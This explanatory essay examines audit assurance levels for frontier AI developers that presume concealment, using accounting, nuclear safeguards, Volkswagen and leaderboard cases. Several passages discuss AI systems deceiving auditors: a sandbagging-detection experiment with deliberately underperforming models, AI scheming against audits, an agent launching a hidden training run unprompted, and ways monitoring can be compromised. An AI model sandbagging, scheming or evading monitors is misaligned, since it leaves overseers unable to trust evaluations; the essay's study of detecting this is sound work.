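# Assurance levels that presume an AI developer may conceal evidence

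## What does it mean for an audit to assume that it may be deceived?

In frontier AI auditing, independent experts examine the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems to check whether their claims about safety and security are true. No audit can check everything, so some proposals grade audits by how much confidence readers can place in them. At the top grades, auditors must be able to stand by their conclusion even if the company, or someone inside it, has been hiding evidence from them. This rules out much of the evidence auditors ordinarily rely on.

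*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed scheme for auditing these companies, which people in the field call frontier developers. The paper has 48 authors, not all of whom endorse every part of it. It defines a frontier system as a general-purpose AI system whose performance on a broad range of tests is no more than a year behind the best. A frontier developer is a company that trains such a system from scratch or substantially extends an existing one. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all qualify. The scheme mainly concerns companies that keep their models' weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) private.

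AI developers make many claims about safety and security. A developer may say that its model gives no real help to someone planning a cyberattack, that the filters which block dangerous requests are running in the version customers use, or that thieves could not easily copy the model's weights. It may also say that it has not done something, such as train a model this year using more than a certain amount of computation.

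Nobody outside the company can check that claim from public information. Customers can test the product on sale, but their tests won't reveal a model that the company trained and never released. More generally, as Brundage and colleagues point out, companies seldom publish the exact conditions of a test or disclose whether they left out bad findings, and they run some systems only internally. Some of the secrecy is legitimate, since a full description of the safeguards would help people who want to break them. When a developer gives outside testers more access than the public has, it usually does so under a private contract, and it can influence the timing and scope of their work and what they publish.

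In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims, giving other people grounds to rely on them. A frontier AI audit differs from a product test because the auditors see non-public information and examine the whole company as well as its models. To check the claim about size, they might ask for training logs and records of how the company used its chips, and interview the engineers who run the chips.

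An assurance level is a stated grade of confidence in the auditors' conclusion, tied to what they checked and what they took on trust. Accounting has two levels, limited and reasonable. For limited assurance, an accountant mostly asks questions and checks figures for plausibility, then reports that nothing came to light suggesting that the accounts are materially wrong. Reasonable assurance, the grade that a full audit gives, requires enough testing for the auditor to state positively that the accounts are free of material misstatement. *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's standard on fraud, describes reasonable assurance as high but not absolute.

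Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which differ in what auditors assume. Auditors at AAL-1 spend a few weeks or months on one system and take the company's statements largely at face value. At AAL-2 they spend longer and gather most of the evidence themselves, but they still assume that the areas they sampled are typical and that the company is not actively deceiving them. Brundage and colleagues list undisclosed training runs among the things auditors would miss at either level, so an audit at AAL-1 or AAL-2 could not show whether our developer trained an oversized model. Only AAL-3 and AAL-4 are designed to deal with deliberate deception.

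### Error, negligence and concealment

The developer's claim could be false because of honest error, negligence or concealment. An engineer adding up the year's computing might forget that one run crashed and restarted, and so count only half of it, which would be an honest error. It would be negligence if nobody kept proper records for one of the company's computing clusters and the executive who signs the statement never asked about it. Concealment requires somebody who knows about the large run and hides it from the auditors, for example by deleting the log, labelling the run as customer traffic, or showing them every data centre but one.

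The IAASB distinguishes fraud from error by whether the underlying action was intentional, so ordinary carelessness counts as error. In AI auditing, it helps to treat negligence as a separate category, because Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-2 audit to catch sloppy safety practices but miss sophisticated fraud. Auditors may not know at first whether they are looking at negligence or fraud. Brundage and colleagues note that a developer that cannot account for all of its computing may have a poor grasp of its own activities or may be trying to mislead.

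Audit methods that work well against mistakes can fail completely against concealment. Suppose a developer hands over a list of 1,000 training runs, and its staff have misrecorded 5 per cent of them by mistake. An auditor who rechecks 60 entries at random has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error, because the chance that all 60 are correct is about 0.95^60, or roughly 0.05. Now suppose the staff recorded every run on the list correctly but deliberately left off one large run. The auditor will find nothing wrong, even after checking all 1,000 entries.

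Cross-checking has a similar weakness. Comparing two teams' records is a good way to find errors, because the teams will seldom make the same honest mistake, but somebody who controls both records can make them agree. Interviews also work much less well on staff whom a manager has briefed than on staff who have nothing to hide.

What these failures have in common is easiest to see in terms of probability. Evidence supports a claim to the extent that the auditor would be less likely to see it if the claim were false. The relevant quantity is the ratio

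P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false).

If the company is honest, an oversized training run would almost certainly appear in its log, so a clean log is strong evidence that no such run took place. If the company would doctor the log, a clean one is about equally likely whether or not the run took place, so the auditor learns almost nothing from it.

Accountants have long accepted a version of this assumption. The IAASB warns auditors that procedures that are effective at detecting error may not detect fraud, and that they are more likely to miss a material misstatement when it results from fraud than from error. The risk is higher still when managers commit the fraud, because they can often manipulate the records or override the controls that would stop other employees.

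### A rule for designing audits

Auditors who presume deception design the audit so that its conclusion holds even if the audited party is trying to mislead them. They need not suspect that the company is lying. An ordinary audit of our developer supports the statement "if these logs are complete and genuine, the company trained no model above the limit". An audit that presumes deception must support the same claim without that condition. The auditors therefore give little weight to anything the company could have produced just as easily if the claim were false, and they look for evidence it could not have faked, or could have faked only with great difficulty and risk.

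The rule is not an accusation, because it applies equally to every company before anything is known about its conduct. A suspicion concerns a particular company and begins with some sign of wrongdoing. Honest developers arguably gain most from the stricter rule. A true statement about training runs reads the same as a false one, so a truthful company can set itself apart only by passing a check that a liar would have failed. Brundage and colleagues have in mind people who would need such a check when they write of stakeholders who are "strongly skeptical" of the companies.

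An assumption of deception is incomplete until the auditors specify how capable the deceiver is. A lone employee with access to one cluster can do far less than a company that designs its own data centres and instructs all of its staff, so an audit that would expose the employee might not expose the company. "Assumes deception" therefore covers a range of standards, and a reader needs to know what resources the auditors assumed the deceiver had and which other assumptions they still made.

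### What accountants and nuclear inspectors presume

Two established professions have faced the same problem and settled it differently.

Financial auditors must be sceptical, but ISA 200, the IAASB's general standard on auditing, lets them accept records and documents as genuine unless they have reason to believe otherwise. The board's revised fraud standard, which applies to audits of periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, requires the audit team to discuss how managers or employees could commit fraudulent reporting and conceal it. Auditors must investigate if something leads them to believe that a document may not be authentic. The standard's examples of such signs include duplicated serial numbers and an electronic file last edited after the date the company supposedly finalised it. Auditors do not have to carry out procedures designed specifically to find forgeries.

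That permission has become contentious. The same sentence used to appear in the fraud standard, but the board removed it in the 2025 revision. According to the IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2025), a staff paper that explains the board's decisions, accounting firms objected because they feared that readers would take the deletion as widening the auditor's duties. Regulators mostly wanted the board to delete the equivalent words from ISA 200 as well. The board has since proposed doing so and is taking comments until 15 December 2026 (IAASB, 2026). The effect would be limited, since the AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a summary by Australia's standard-setter, notes that auditors would still not need to consider the authenticity of every record.

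The board also declined to ask auditors for a "suspicious mindset". It wanted to avoid blurring a financial audit with a forensic one, which investigates possible wrongdoing. The IAASB's staff observe that powers such as searching for and seizing documents belong to investigators. Accountants are therefore sceptical, but much of that scepticism applies only after they notice a warning sign, which a skilled concealer takes care not to give.

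The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that states keep the nuclear material covered by their agreements out of weapons. For a state that has placed all of its nuclear material under inspection, the agency's planners work out the technically plausible routes by which the state could obtain enough material for a bomb. The agency's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022 edition) gives an example in which the state diverts declared spent fuel, secretly reprocesses it at a declared plant, and converts the product to plutonium metal at an undeclared location. Inspectors then choose measures that could detect activity along such routes. This analysis of routes, according to the glossary, "does not involve judgements about a State's intention".

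The IAEA also plans for ways a state might conceal what it has done, including tampering with surveillance equipment, falsifying shipping records, replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies, and borrowing material from another facility during an inspection. Our developer could do something similar to the last of these by switching the chips in a hidden training run over to ordinary customer traffic on the day the auditors visit.

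The IAEA's inspections used to centre on the facilities that states had declared. After it discovered undeclared material and activities at undeclared locations in some of the states it was inspecting, it began a programme in 1993 to verify that declarations were complete as well as correct. It adjusts its effort for each state according to six factors, including the state's technical capabilities and the extent of its cooperation, but it insists on assessing these from facts. The IAEA promises "credible" assurance and says that absolute assurance is impossible.

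To check the claim about training runs, an accountant would start with the company's logs and look for signs that something is wrong with them. An inspector would start with the ways a company could train a large model unseen and work out whether the auditors would notice each one. An audit that presumes deception follows the inspector's approach. This approach costs more and is more intrusive, and the IAEA can use it partly because states have signed agreements that allow inspectors in. No comparable general agreement obliges AI developers to admit auditors on those terms.

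### Who the deceiver might be

"The company" is a loose way of naming the deceiver, and the precautions that make sense depend on who is actually hiding something.

Accountants find deception by a company's leadership the hardest case. Executives who wanted to hide an oversized training run could order it, keep it out of the records and decide which engineers the auditors meet. The company's internal checks would help little, because the people who run them answer to the same executives. Auditors would need sources of evidence that the leadership does not control.

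A group of staff might also act without the leadership's knowledge. A research team could relabel a large training run as routine testing, and the chief executive could then sign a statement that is sincere but false. Auditors who had confirmed the chief executive's honesty would still know little about the run. But in this case the leadership and the auditors both want to uncover the deception, and the company's own controls can help to expose the team. Even a small act may do serious damage, and Brundage and colleagues give the example of somebody carrying a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick.

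The newest possible source of deception is the AI system itself. Brundage and colleagues write that auditors will eventually need techniques that can rule out deception "by human or machine", and in January 2026 they thought that AI systems capable of very sophisticated scheming against an audit were at least a few months away. That minimum has now passed. The worry applies more to claims about what a model can do than to claims about its size, because a model might deliberately do badly in a test, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* describes an experiment at the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models. One team trained five models, some of which underperformed on chosen tests, and another team tried ten methods of finding out which. Studying the models' outputs hardly helped. Examining their internal activity worked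 better, until the first team added odd behaviours that set off false alarms. Training an underperforming model on a single worked example from the test restored its full performance every time, but the same training also raised the scores of models that had hidden nothing, so it was a poor way to tell the two apart. The researchers had built the underperformance in, and they caution that a model that had to work out for itself when to fail might be easier to catch.

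## Which proposed levels make that assumption, and what do they promise?

In the scheme Brundage and colleagues propose, AAL-1 and AAL-2 assume the company acts in good faith, and AAL-3 is the first level to presume that it may deceive its auditors. An AAL-1 team, often from a single organisation, queries one system from outside, reads the documents the company provides and interviews a few key staff. It might conclude that in three weeks it found no evidence that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. AAL-2 auditors rerun a sample of the company's own safety tests, read the records of its release decisions and check that they are testing the model customers use. They might state that they reproduced the company's results and that it followed its release procedure for a particular product. An AAL-2 audit can expose a company that reports only its flattering test results,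 but not one that keeps a second model off every list the auditors see.

A level indicates how confident auditors are in their findings, good or bad, so they could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. The levels differ in how many ways the auditors could still be wrong. Brundage and colleagues worry especially about what they call abstraction errors, in which auditors wrongly extend a correct finding about one part of a company to the whole. They might find the flagship product well controlled while a riskier model runs inside the company, or test a configuration that the company changes a week later. A company can cause such errors by accident, or on purpose by steering the auditors towards its best-behaved system.

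### What AAL-3 and AAL-4 require

| | AAL-3 (high assurance) | AAL-4 (very high assurance) |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Continuous, with a lead auditor engaged for several years | Continuous |
| Access | The inner workings of all models; detailed logs; any system, process or decision; all relevant staff; internal messages about safety and security | As at AAL-3, plus training data, deployment settings and physical sites at short notice |
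| Methods | Automated monitoring of models and chip use; review of major decisions as they happen; periodic technical deep-dives | Hardware attestation; tamper-evident logs; destructive testing of chips; unannounced inspections; whistleblower bounties; attacks on the verification tools themselves |
| Auditors | Several accredited firms, and an oversight body that can inspect the audit | Several independently selected teams with no shared dependencies; probably governments too |
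| Should detect | Most concealment, including undisclosed major training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs and selective disclosure |
| Could miss | Compromised monitoring; collusion among several parties; compromised chip supply chains | Wholly novel evasion; unknown flaws in long-used, well-studied cryptography |
| Example conclusion | Compute accounting shows no undisclosed run above the agreed threshold | The company kept to agreed limits on fine-tuning for dangerous capabilities, even allowing for attempts at evasion |

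At AAL-3 all of the company's activities are in scope by default, and the auditors can look into anything that concerns them. They also monitor the company continuously, which makes hiding something much harder. To hide a training run from an AAL-2 audit, a manager has to keep it out of the sample. Under AAL-3 the manager has to keep it out of the chip-use records, which the auditors monitor automatically, and out of the internal messages they can read. Everyone who knows about the run must also keep quiet in interviews throughout the audit, which may last years. If the company makes a material change, its certification is automatically downgraded until the auditors have reviewed the change.

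Brundage and colleagues describe an AAL-3 conclusion as highly likely to be true, subject to the auditors' assumptions that their monitoring works as intended and that at least one of them is honest and competent.

If somebody has compromised the monitoring, the auditors will keep receiving reassuring data, and anything they infer from it is suspect. This is a serious gap because much of the monitoring has to run on or beside machines that the company operates.

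The assumption about the auditors allows most of them to be careless or corrupt, as long as one is not. But if the lead auditor sends the chip records to one subcontractor and the tests for biological weapons risk to another, an honest biologist cannot make up for a corrupt chip specialist. The assumption therefore helps only if more than one team sees each important piece of evidence, and if the honest team can report to somebody the others do not control. The oversight body, which receives unredacted reports, partly meets the second condition.

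An insurer or a corporate customer could reasonably accept both assumptions. A rival government probably could not if the stakes were very high, because it may believe that the company's home state could subvert the monitoring software or pressure every auditor. AAL-3 assumes that neither has happened.

AAL-4 is meant for very sceptical readers. The auditors assume the company may have attacked their verification system, so they hire specialists to attack it first. They take some chips apart to look for tampering. Several teams verify the same things independently, so fooling or bribing one team is not enough. Brundage and colleagues want the conclusion to hold against "highly resourced and motivated actors aggressively exploiting opportunities to cheat". An AAL-4 audit still rests on assumptions, but if one that mattered to a key safety claim failed, the auditors should notice quickly, before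 significant harm occurs.

AAL-4 does not cover cheating techniques that nobody on the auditors' side has thought of, or undiscovered flaws in cryptographic algorithms that have been used and studied for a long time. The exception for novel techniques applies only to those unknown to verification designers with ample resources, so it does not excuse designers who missed a technique because they lacked money or time. The cryptographic exception is harder to contain, because if every team relies on the same signature algorithm to show that logs are genuine, a flaw in it would mislead all of them.

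Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that auditors have no settled meaning for "very high assurance". Accountants stop at reasonable assurance. They took the idea of a higher level from the verification of arms control agreements, because they think agreements between the United States and China on AI safety may eventually need AAL-4. They add that domestic regulators could need it too if AI becomes dangerous enough. Readers of a company's accounts can draw on decades of experience of how often clean audit reports turn out to be wrong, but there is no such experience for AAL-4.

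Brundage and colleagues have tightened both levels since an earlier version of their paper. That version listed compromised hardware supply chains among the things an AAL-4 audit could miss. The latest version moves this exception to AAL-3, so AAL-4 auditors must cope with chips altered before delivery. The earlier version also excused unknown vulnerabilities in cryptographic tools generally, whereas the latest excuses only those in well-studied algorithms, so a bug in newly written logging software would no longer be excused. At AAL-3, the earlier version barred auditors from depending on a single client for their revenue, and the latest requires the money to come from someone other than the audited company. These changes make the upper levels more valuable to a sceptical reader but harder to achieve, and the proposers already considered AAL-4 infeasible.

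### One claim at four levels

Auditors at all four levels could comment on our developer's claim that it has carried out no undisclosed training run above the agreed threshold, and their statements might look much alike in a press release.

At AAL-1, the auditors have little evidence about the claim beyond the company's written statements on how it trains its models. They could say, "The company states that it has made no such run, and nothing we saw contradicts this." But they examine one system for a few weeks, so they would probably miss a contradiction if there were one.

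AAL-2 auditors also have records of how the company allocated its computing, along with samples of its logs. They could say that the records they examined show no run above the threshold. This gives much stronger assurance than AAL-1 about the runs the company disclosed, but hardly any more about undisclosed runs, because the company supplied the records. A careful auditor would add that the conclusion assumes the records are complete.

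AAL-3 is the first level to offer meaningful assurance about undisclosed runs. The auditors compare the computing the company could have done with the uses they can account for, and look for a gap big enough to hide a run of that size. Brundage and colleagues suggest the conclusion that "compute accounting confirms no undisclosed runs exceeding the agreed threshold". They expect AAL-3 auditors to detect major undisclosed runs only "given adequate compute accounting", and the two assumptions about monitoring and honest auditors still apply. An AAL-3 audit might miss collusion among several parties, such as a developer secretly renting a cluster from a cloud company that agreed to keep it out of both firms' books.

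An AAL-4 auditor could say that no secret training run took place, even if the company was willing to hide one. An employee of the cloud company might report a hidden cluster for a bounty, or inspectors might find it on an unannounced visit. Evidence from the chips would make it harder to pass off training as other work. The auditors could also set a lower threshold for the size of run they cover, because AAL-4 is supposed to expose even fairly small hidden runs. They still could not rule out a run hidden by a method that nobody has yet imagined.

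### Grading an audit by its weakest part

Real audits will not always fit a single level. One might combine hardware attestation and surprise inspections with an auditing firm that the company chose and pays. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) handles such mixed cases by scoring an audit from 0 to 3 on three scales and taking the lowest score as its grade. The paper presents a protocol for auditing AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with limited supervision. The protocol applies equally when the auditor is an AI agent.

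One scale rates audits by who controls the auditor. Self-review scores 0, and a second team in the same reporting line scores 1. An outside firm scores 2 if the audited organisation hires and pays it. An auditor scores 3 only if a third party appoints and pays it and it has enforceable rights of access.

Another scale measures what the auditor shares with the audited system. An AI auditor built on the same model, with the same tools and hosting, scores 0, while one from a different vendor that shares at most a cloud provider scores 2. Reaching 3 takes an auditor that shares no trained component with the system, or fixed rules that anyone can rerun without the company's help. Sharing matters because systems with common parts tend to fail on the same things. If the system and its auditor each miss a fault with probability p, and their misses have correlation ρ, the chance that both miss it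 is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

If each of the two misses 10 per cent of faults (p) and their misses are independent, both miss 1 fault in 100. Ghanem and Al-Bander estimate the correlation between misses (ρ) at about 0.44, from a test of nine AI judges from seven model families. At that value, both miss about 5 faults in 100. If ρ is 1, the auditor catches no faults that the other misses.

The remaining scale rates evidence by who could have altered it without being noticed. An agent's own account of its actions scores 0, and logs that its provider controls score 1. Signed records score 2 if an outside witness holds their digital fingerprints, which would reveal any later change. The top score goes to records made inside hardware that attests to the software it is running, because the provider cannot easily fabricate them there.

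Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit by its lowest score because somebody who wants an undeserved clean report needs only one weak point. An auditor the company controls will sign anything, an auditor with the same blind spots as the system will miss the same faults, and doctored records will support whatever story the company likes. In their example, a regulator appoints the auditor (3), who uses the audited system's own model (0) to study self-reported logs (0). The average score would be 1, but their rule grades the audit 0.

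Ghanem and Al-Bander also work through a case in which an AI agent matches a company's invoices with its purchase orders and flags discrepancies. They consider four kinds of fault, including a hidden instruction in a supplier's note and an operator who rewrites the agent's log afterwards. An internal audit team checks the agent with a second agent from the same model family, using the provider's logs. In their mathematical model, this audit finds and reports 5.9 per cent of the faults of two kinds and none of the others. Another auditor has top scores for appointment and for separate technology but has to rely on the same alterable logs. It catches at least 86 per cent of the faults that leave a trace in the logs but has no chance of detecting the rewritten log. Ghanem and Al-Bander chose the model's inputs, so the percentages illustrate the argument and do not measure any real audit. The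 zero detection rates are more robust because they follow from the premise that an auditor cannot detect changes to an alterable log from the log itself.

Ghanem and Al-Bander describe weaknesses in grading an audit by its lowest score. They ran all 64 possible combinations of scores through their model. The lowest score overstated an audit's protection against the worst kind of fault in about 27 per cent of combinations, and the average overstated it in 92 per cent. Multiplying the scores overstated it in 16 per cent, but understated it more often than the lowest score did. The scales aren't calibrated against one another, so a 2 for appointment may not represent the same protection as a 2 for evidence. In the model, an in-house team with separate technology and attested records (1, 3, 3) does better against the worst fault than an audit scoring 2 throughout, although its grade is lower.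 Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to publish all three scores and treat the grade as a summary.

### Should the same rule bind AAL-4?

AAL-4 assumes the same kind of adversary as the rule does, one who looks for a single weak point and can exploit it. An audit with surprise inspections, several teams and government backing should not count as AAL-4 for our developer's claim if its evidence ultimately comes from logs that the developer could rewrite. The rule should apply to that extent.

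Ghanem and Al-Bander's scoring would also expose a weakness in the AAL-4 specification that a reader might miss. Brundage and colleagues require the audit teams to share no dependencies with one another, while Ghanem and Al-Bander ask what an audit team shares with the system it is auditing. A team that used the developer's own model to search the developer's logs might be independent of every other team and still score 0. This could easily happen, since auditors who want the strongest AI tools have few suppliers to choose from, and those suppliers are among the companies they audit.

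However, the lowest-score rule should not apply to everything in an AAL-4 audit, because some parts back up others. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) identifies more than 20 ways to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI and groups them into six layers, each with one mechanism for every sub-goal of verification. Within a layer, the lowest score is the right one, because a cheater will target the sub-goal with the weakest mechanism. But if each layer could expose the cheating by itself, the cheater has to get past all of them. Taking the lowest score across layers would then wrongly lower a strong audit's score when the auditor added a modest staff tip line.

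Extra teams add less protection than they seem to if they can all fail for the same reason. Suppose that three teams would each miss a hidden run 10 per cent of the time, for unrelated reasons. All three would miss it only once in a thousand cases. If there is also a 5 per cent chance that software they all use hides the run from everyone, the chance that all three miss it rises to about 5.1 per cent, and adding more teams can never bring it below 5 per cent. Ghanem and Al-Bander use the same arithmetic for groups of AI auditors that share a model, and it supports the AAL-4 requirement that teams share nothing.

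A sensible rule for AAL-4 would be to require at least one line of evidence with no weak link, and to count additional lines only so far as they are separate from it. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, applies a gentler version of this idea. It ranks confidence in a safeguard in four steps: the safeguard exists, somebody has reviewed its design, measurements show that it works, and an independent party has verified those measurements. Independence has its own scale but also limits the confidence ranking, so a team that measures its own safeguard cannot get past the third step, however good the results are. AAL-4 could set similar limits, such as a rule that no claim resting only on company-controlled logs can rise above AAL-2.

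Full marks on all three of Ghanem and Al-Bander's scales would not be enough for AAL-4. Their evidence scale is about tampering, and genuine records can still leave a run out, as with the list of 1,000 training runs. Ghanem and Al-Bander separately require each important record to state what it covers and what it leaves out, but a company intent on deception could lie there too. AAL-4 auditors are supposed to catch selective disclosure, so they need an independent way to know how much there was to disclose.

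Assigning levels claim by claim would also make sense. The developer might have AAL-4 evidence about the size of its training runs but much weaker evidence that its model cannot help with a cyberattack. Attestation shows which software ran, not that it behaved well. A single level for the whole company would be too low for the first claim or too high for the second.

### What critics say is missing

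Little published criticism deals with the upper levels directly. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) come closest in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. They describe the AAL scheme as having, to their knowledge, the broadest audit scope in the literature, but point out that neither it nor any other proposal tests whether the people who build AI systems understand what they are building.

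This matters because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75 per cent of their new code. Anthropic also reported that its model Claude led 26 per cent of its research and development work in August 2026, by which it meant that Claude completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised and approved the result. Bodkin and colleagues note that a person can approve something without understanding it.

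The gap weakens AAL-3 and AAL-4 in a way their criticism does not spell out. Interviews and whistleblower bounties can expose a hidden run because people at the company know about it, and one of them may talk. But an engineer who has never read the code that assigns work to the chips can sincerely tell auditors that there are no hidden runs. If an AI agent started the run on its own initiative, there may be nobody who could be caught lying to the auditors or claim the bounty.

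Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors pick a piece of research or engineering work and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI, as in an oral examination. The team must understand all of it collectively, but no one person has to. If they cannot explain it, work on it stops until they can. AAL-3 auditors already have the right to interview all relevant staff, so they could add these examinations without new powers of access, but they would need the power to halt work.

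The upper levels also still lack detail. Brundage wrote in *The Launch of AVERI*, which announced the auditing research institute he co-founded, that the paper provides only a vision and that actual auditing standards need much more detail. He called AEF-1, the first standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an early "bronze standard". Bodkin and colleagues observe that AEF-1 covers outside evaluators' access to AI systems, data and documentation but does not require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who create the systems. AAL-3 auditors would need access to all three.

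## Is there good reason to plan for deception by AI developers?

The argument for presuming deception has four premises. First, developers gain when auditors reach favourable conclusions. Second, developers control most of the evidence. Third, a wrong conclusion about some claims could be disastrous. Fourth, some who want an answer, above all rival governments, will not accept one that depends on the developer's honesty. If all four are true of a claim, an audit that assumes honesty will fail in the case its readers worry about, where the developer is concealing evidence.

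### Do the premises hold?

Developers could clearly gain from deception. They judge whether their own systems are too risky to release while competing with other companies on capability and speed. Brundage and colleagues describe this as a structural conflict of interest, which can put safety teams under pressure to narrow their checks or approve a release early. Auditing could even strengthen the motive. The proposers hope that a good audit will help a company win government contracts and get cheaper insurance, and the more a certificate is worth, the more a company gains by cheating to get it. Still, many companies could profit from lying and do not. Developers lose money and reputation when their systems fail, so managers need honest findings for their own purposes. The incentive to deceive is therefore not enough to show that deception is common.

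The developer in our example also runs the chips, keeps the logs and employs the witnesses. It may choose and pay the auditor as well, and outside evaluators who want to test its next model have a reason to stay on good terms with it. Brundage and colleagues cite the energy company Enron, which paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting before collapsing in an accounting scandal.

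Control over the evidence can do harm even if nobody sets out to deceive. By the time Boeing developed the 737 MAX, the US aviation regulator let the company certify 96 per cent of the aircraft's parts itself. In internal surveys, 39 per cent of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator's interests reported undue pressure from management, and 29 per cent feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. Two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

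A developer does not fully control the evidence, since cloud companies and former employees hold some of it too. It has the most control over evidence about undisclosed training runs and models used only inside the company.

The case for a stricter audit also depends on how much harm a wrong conclusion would do. Suppose the stricter audit costs an extra $4 million a year, and there is a 1 per cent chance each year that the company is hiding something only this audit would find. The extra spending is worthwhile if finding it would prevent more than $400 million of harm. A hidden model that could help somebody make a biological weapon might well do that much harm, while a chatbot that invents references would not. Nobody knows the real probability, and people who consider catastrophic misuse far-fetched will put the harm much lower. Brundage and colleagues accept that cheaper audits are appropriate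 when errors matter less. For now they recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, so they are not asking for concealment to be presumed in every audit today.

Unlike the other premises, the one about sceptical outsiders could be true even if every developer were honest. A rival government has no reason to trust a developer's documents as readily as a financial auditor may trust a client's. But its scepticism creates a need for stricter audits only if the states concerned have agreed on something to verify.

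### How Volkswagen cheated a test

Volkswagen is an example of a large company running a long deception against technically competent examiners, which the points above do not provide. Its case is also unusually well documented because the company pleaded guilty.

In 2006, Volkswagen engineers began designing a diesel engine to meet stricter American limits on nitrogen oxides, pollutants that contribute to smog and breathing problems. According to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* (2017), which draws on the charging documents and the statement of facts filed in court, the engineers realised that they could not meet the limits with a car that enough Americans would want to buy, so they decided to cheat.

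Regulators measured emissions on a dynamometer, a kind of treadmill for cars, while the car followed a published driving pattern. Volkswagen's software detected this pattern from inputs such as steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, according to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* (2015). During a test, the software turned the emission controls fully on. On the road it cut them back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016.

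Some people inside the company objected at the start, but the head of engine development let the project go ahead. In 2012, parts began to fail in some of the cars, and engineers suspected that the test mode was putting extra strain on the exhaust system. They explained the software to two senior colleagues, who encouraged them to keep hiding it. In 2014, the engineers improved the software so that cars would spend less time in test mode, and installed the new version in cars already on the road. They told regulators that the update would improve durability and emissions.

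The researchers who exposed Volkswagen's cheating were not looking for it. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, had found high emissions from diesel cars on European roads and suspected that American tests were more demanding. It commissioned West Virginia University to test two Volkswagens and a BMW in the United States. Both Volkswagens passed in the laboratory, on a dynamometer. The researchers then fitted the cars with portable sensors and drove them between Southern California and Seattle. The Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times, while the BMW averaged at or below it.

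The university published its results in the spring of 2014, but Volkswagen did not admit the truth until September 2015. In the meantime, the California Air Resources Board, the state's clean-air regulator, worked with the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to find the cause, retesting the cars and asking increasingly specific questions. Volkswagen staff answered with data and presentations that pointed to innocent mechanical faults, and some destroyed documents. The company's admission was also incomplete. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* records that in November 2015 the agency accused the company of using similar software in its larger diesel engines from model year 2014 onwards. Volkswagen officials then told the agency that the software had been in all of its larger American diesels since 2009.

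### What the case says about test design

Volkswagen could beat the emissions test because it knew exactly what the test would be. Regulators had been warned in 1998, when seven makers of truck engines settled similar accusations for more than a billion dollars, yet a decade later cars still went through a predictable laboratory test. The obvious remedy is to add tests that the examined party cannot anticipate or recognise. After the scandal, the EPA told manufacturers that it would look for cheating software, and NACS's *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions* (2015), a trade-press report, says the agency would no longer rely only on laboratory tests.

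Brundage and colleagues want similar precautions for AI. Developers should not be able to watch or influence an auditor's tests, and should promise not to train models on the test questions. They also observe that special treatment for auditors would undermine a test of how well a company stops misuse of its public service, so an auditor would do better with accounts that look like any other customer's. Researchers who test this way may break the company's terms of use, so they need legal protection.

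Comparing behaviour under two conditions can expose cheating even if nobody understands how the cheating works. The university team did not need Volkswagen's source code, because a car that is clean on a treadmill but pollutes heavily on the road already calls for an explanation. The BMW diesel made the result more convincing by staying within the limit on the same roads. AI auditors could likewise compare a model's behaviour in a formal evaluation with its behaviour in ordinary use. However, a difference would not show who was responsible, since a model might learn to recognise tests without anyone at the company intending it.

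The Volkswagen case is also a reason not to rely heavily on insiders to speak up. Engineers disagreed about the plan and others later explained it to senior staff, yet it ran for years before an outside measurement exposed it. AAL-3 auditors would interview staff, as detectives interview witnesses, but they should not assume that a secret shared by many people will get out.

On-road measurement of cars is a good example of how to check a product on sale, but a similar method would do little to test our developer's claim about undisclosed training runs, because outsiders cannot buy and measure a hidden model.

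### What AI companies have done

An AI developer could mislead outsiders by publishing only its good results, by leaving a system off the list it gives them, or by making a system behave better during tests, as Volkswagen did with its diesel emissions software. The clearest documented AI example involves published results, and it broke no rule of the organisation that ran the test.

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks AI models. A visitor asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that the operators let certain companies test many versions of a model privately and then publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions in a single month before it released Llama 4 in April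 2025.

Choosing the best of many scores raises the published figure even if the versions are equally good. Suppose 27 identical versions are scored, each with a random error of the same standard deviation. The highest score will on average be about two standard deviations above the true value. If a score has a 95 per cent margin of error of 20 points either way, the standard deviation is about 10, so the company gains about 20 points from luck alone. In practice the versions differ, so the winner may really be better, though perhaps only at pleasing the Arena's voters.

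Singh and colleagues also found no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one customers could use. They recommended that the Arena publish every score permanently and limit each company to, for example, three private versions at a time. Several of them worked for Cohere, a smaller AI company with models on the leaderboard. They disclosed that they began the study after noticing that voters saw one of those models unusually rarely. They also submitted private versions themselves to measure the benefit of doing so.

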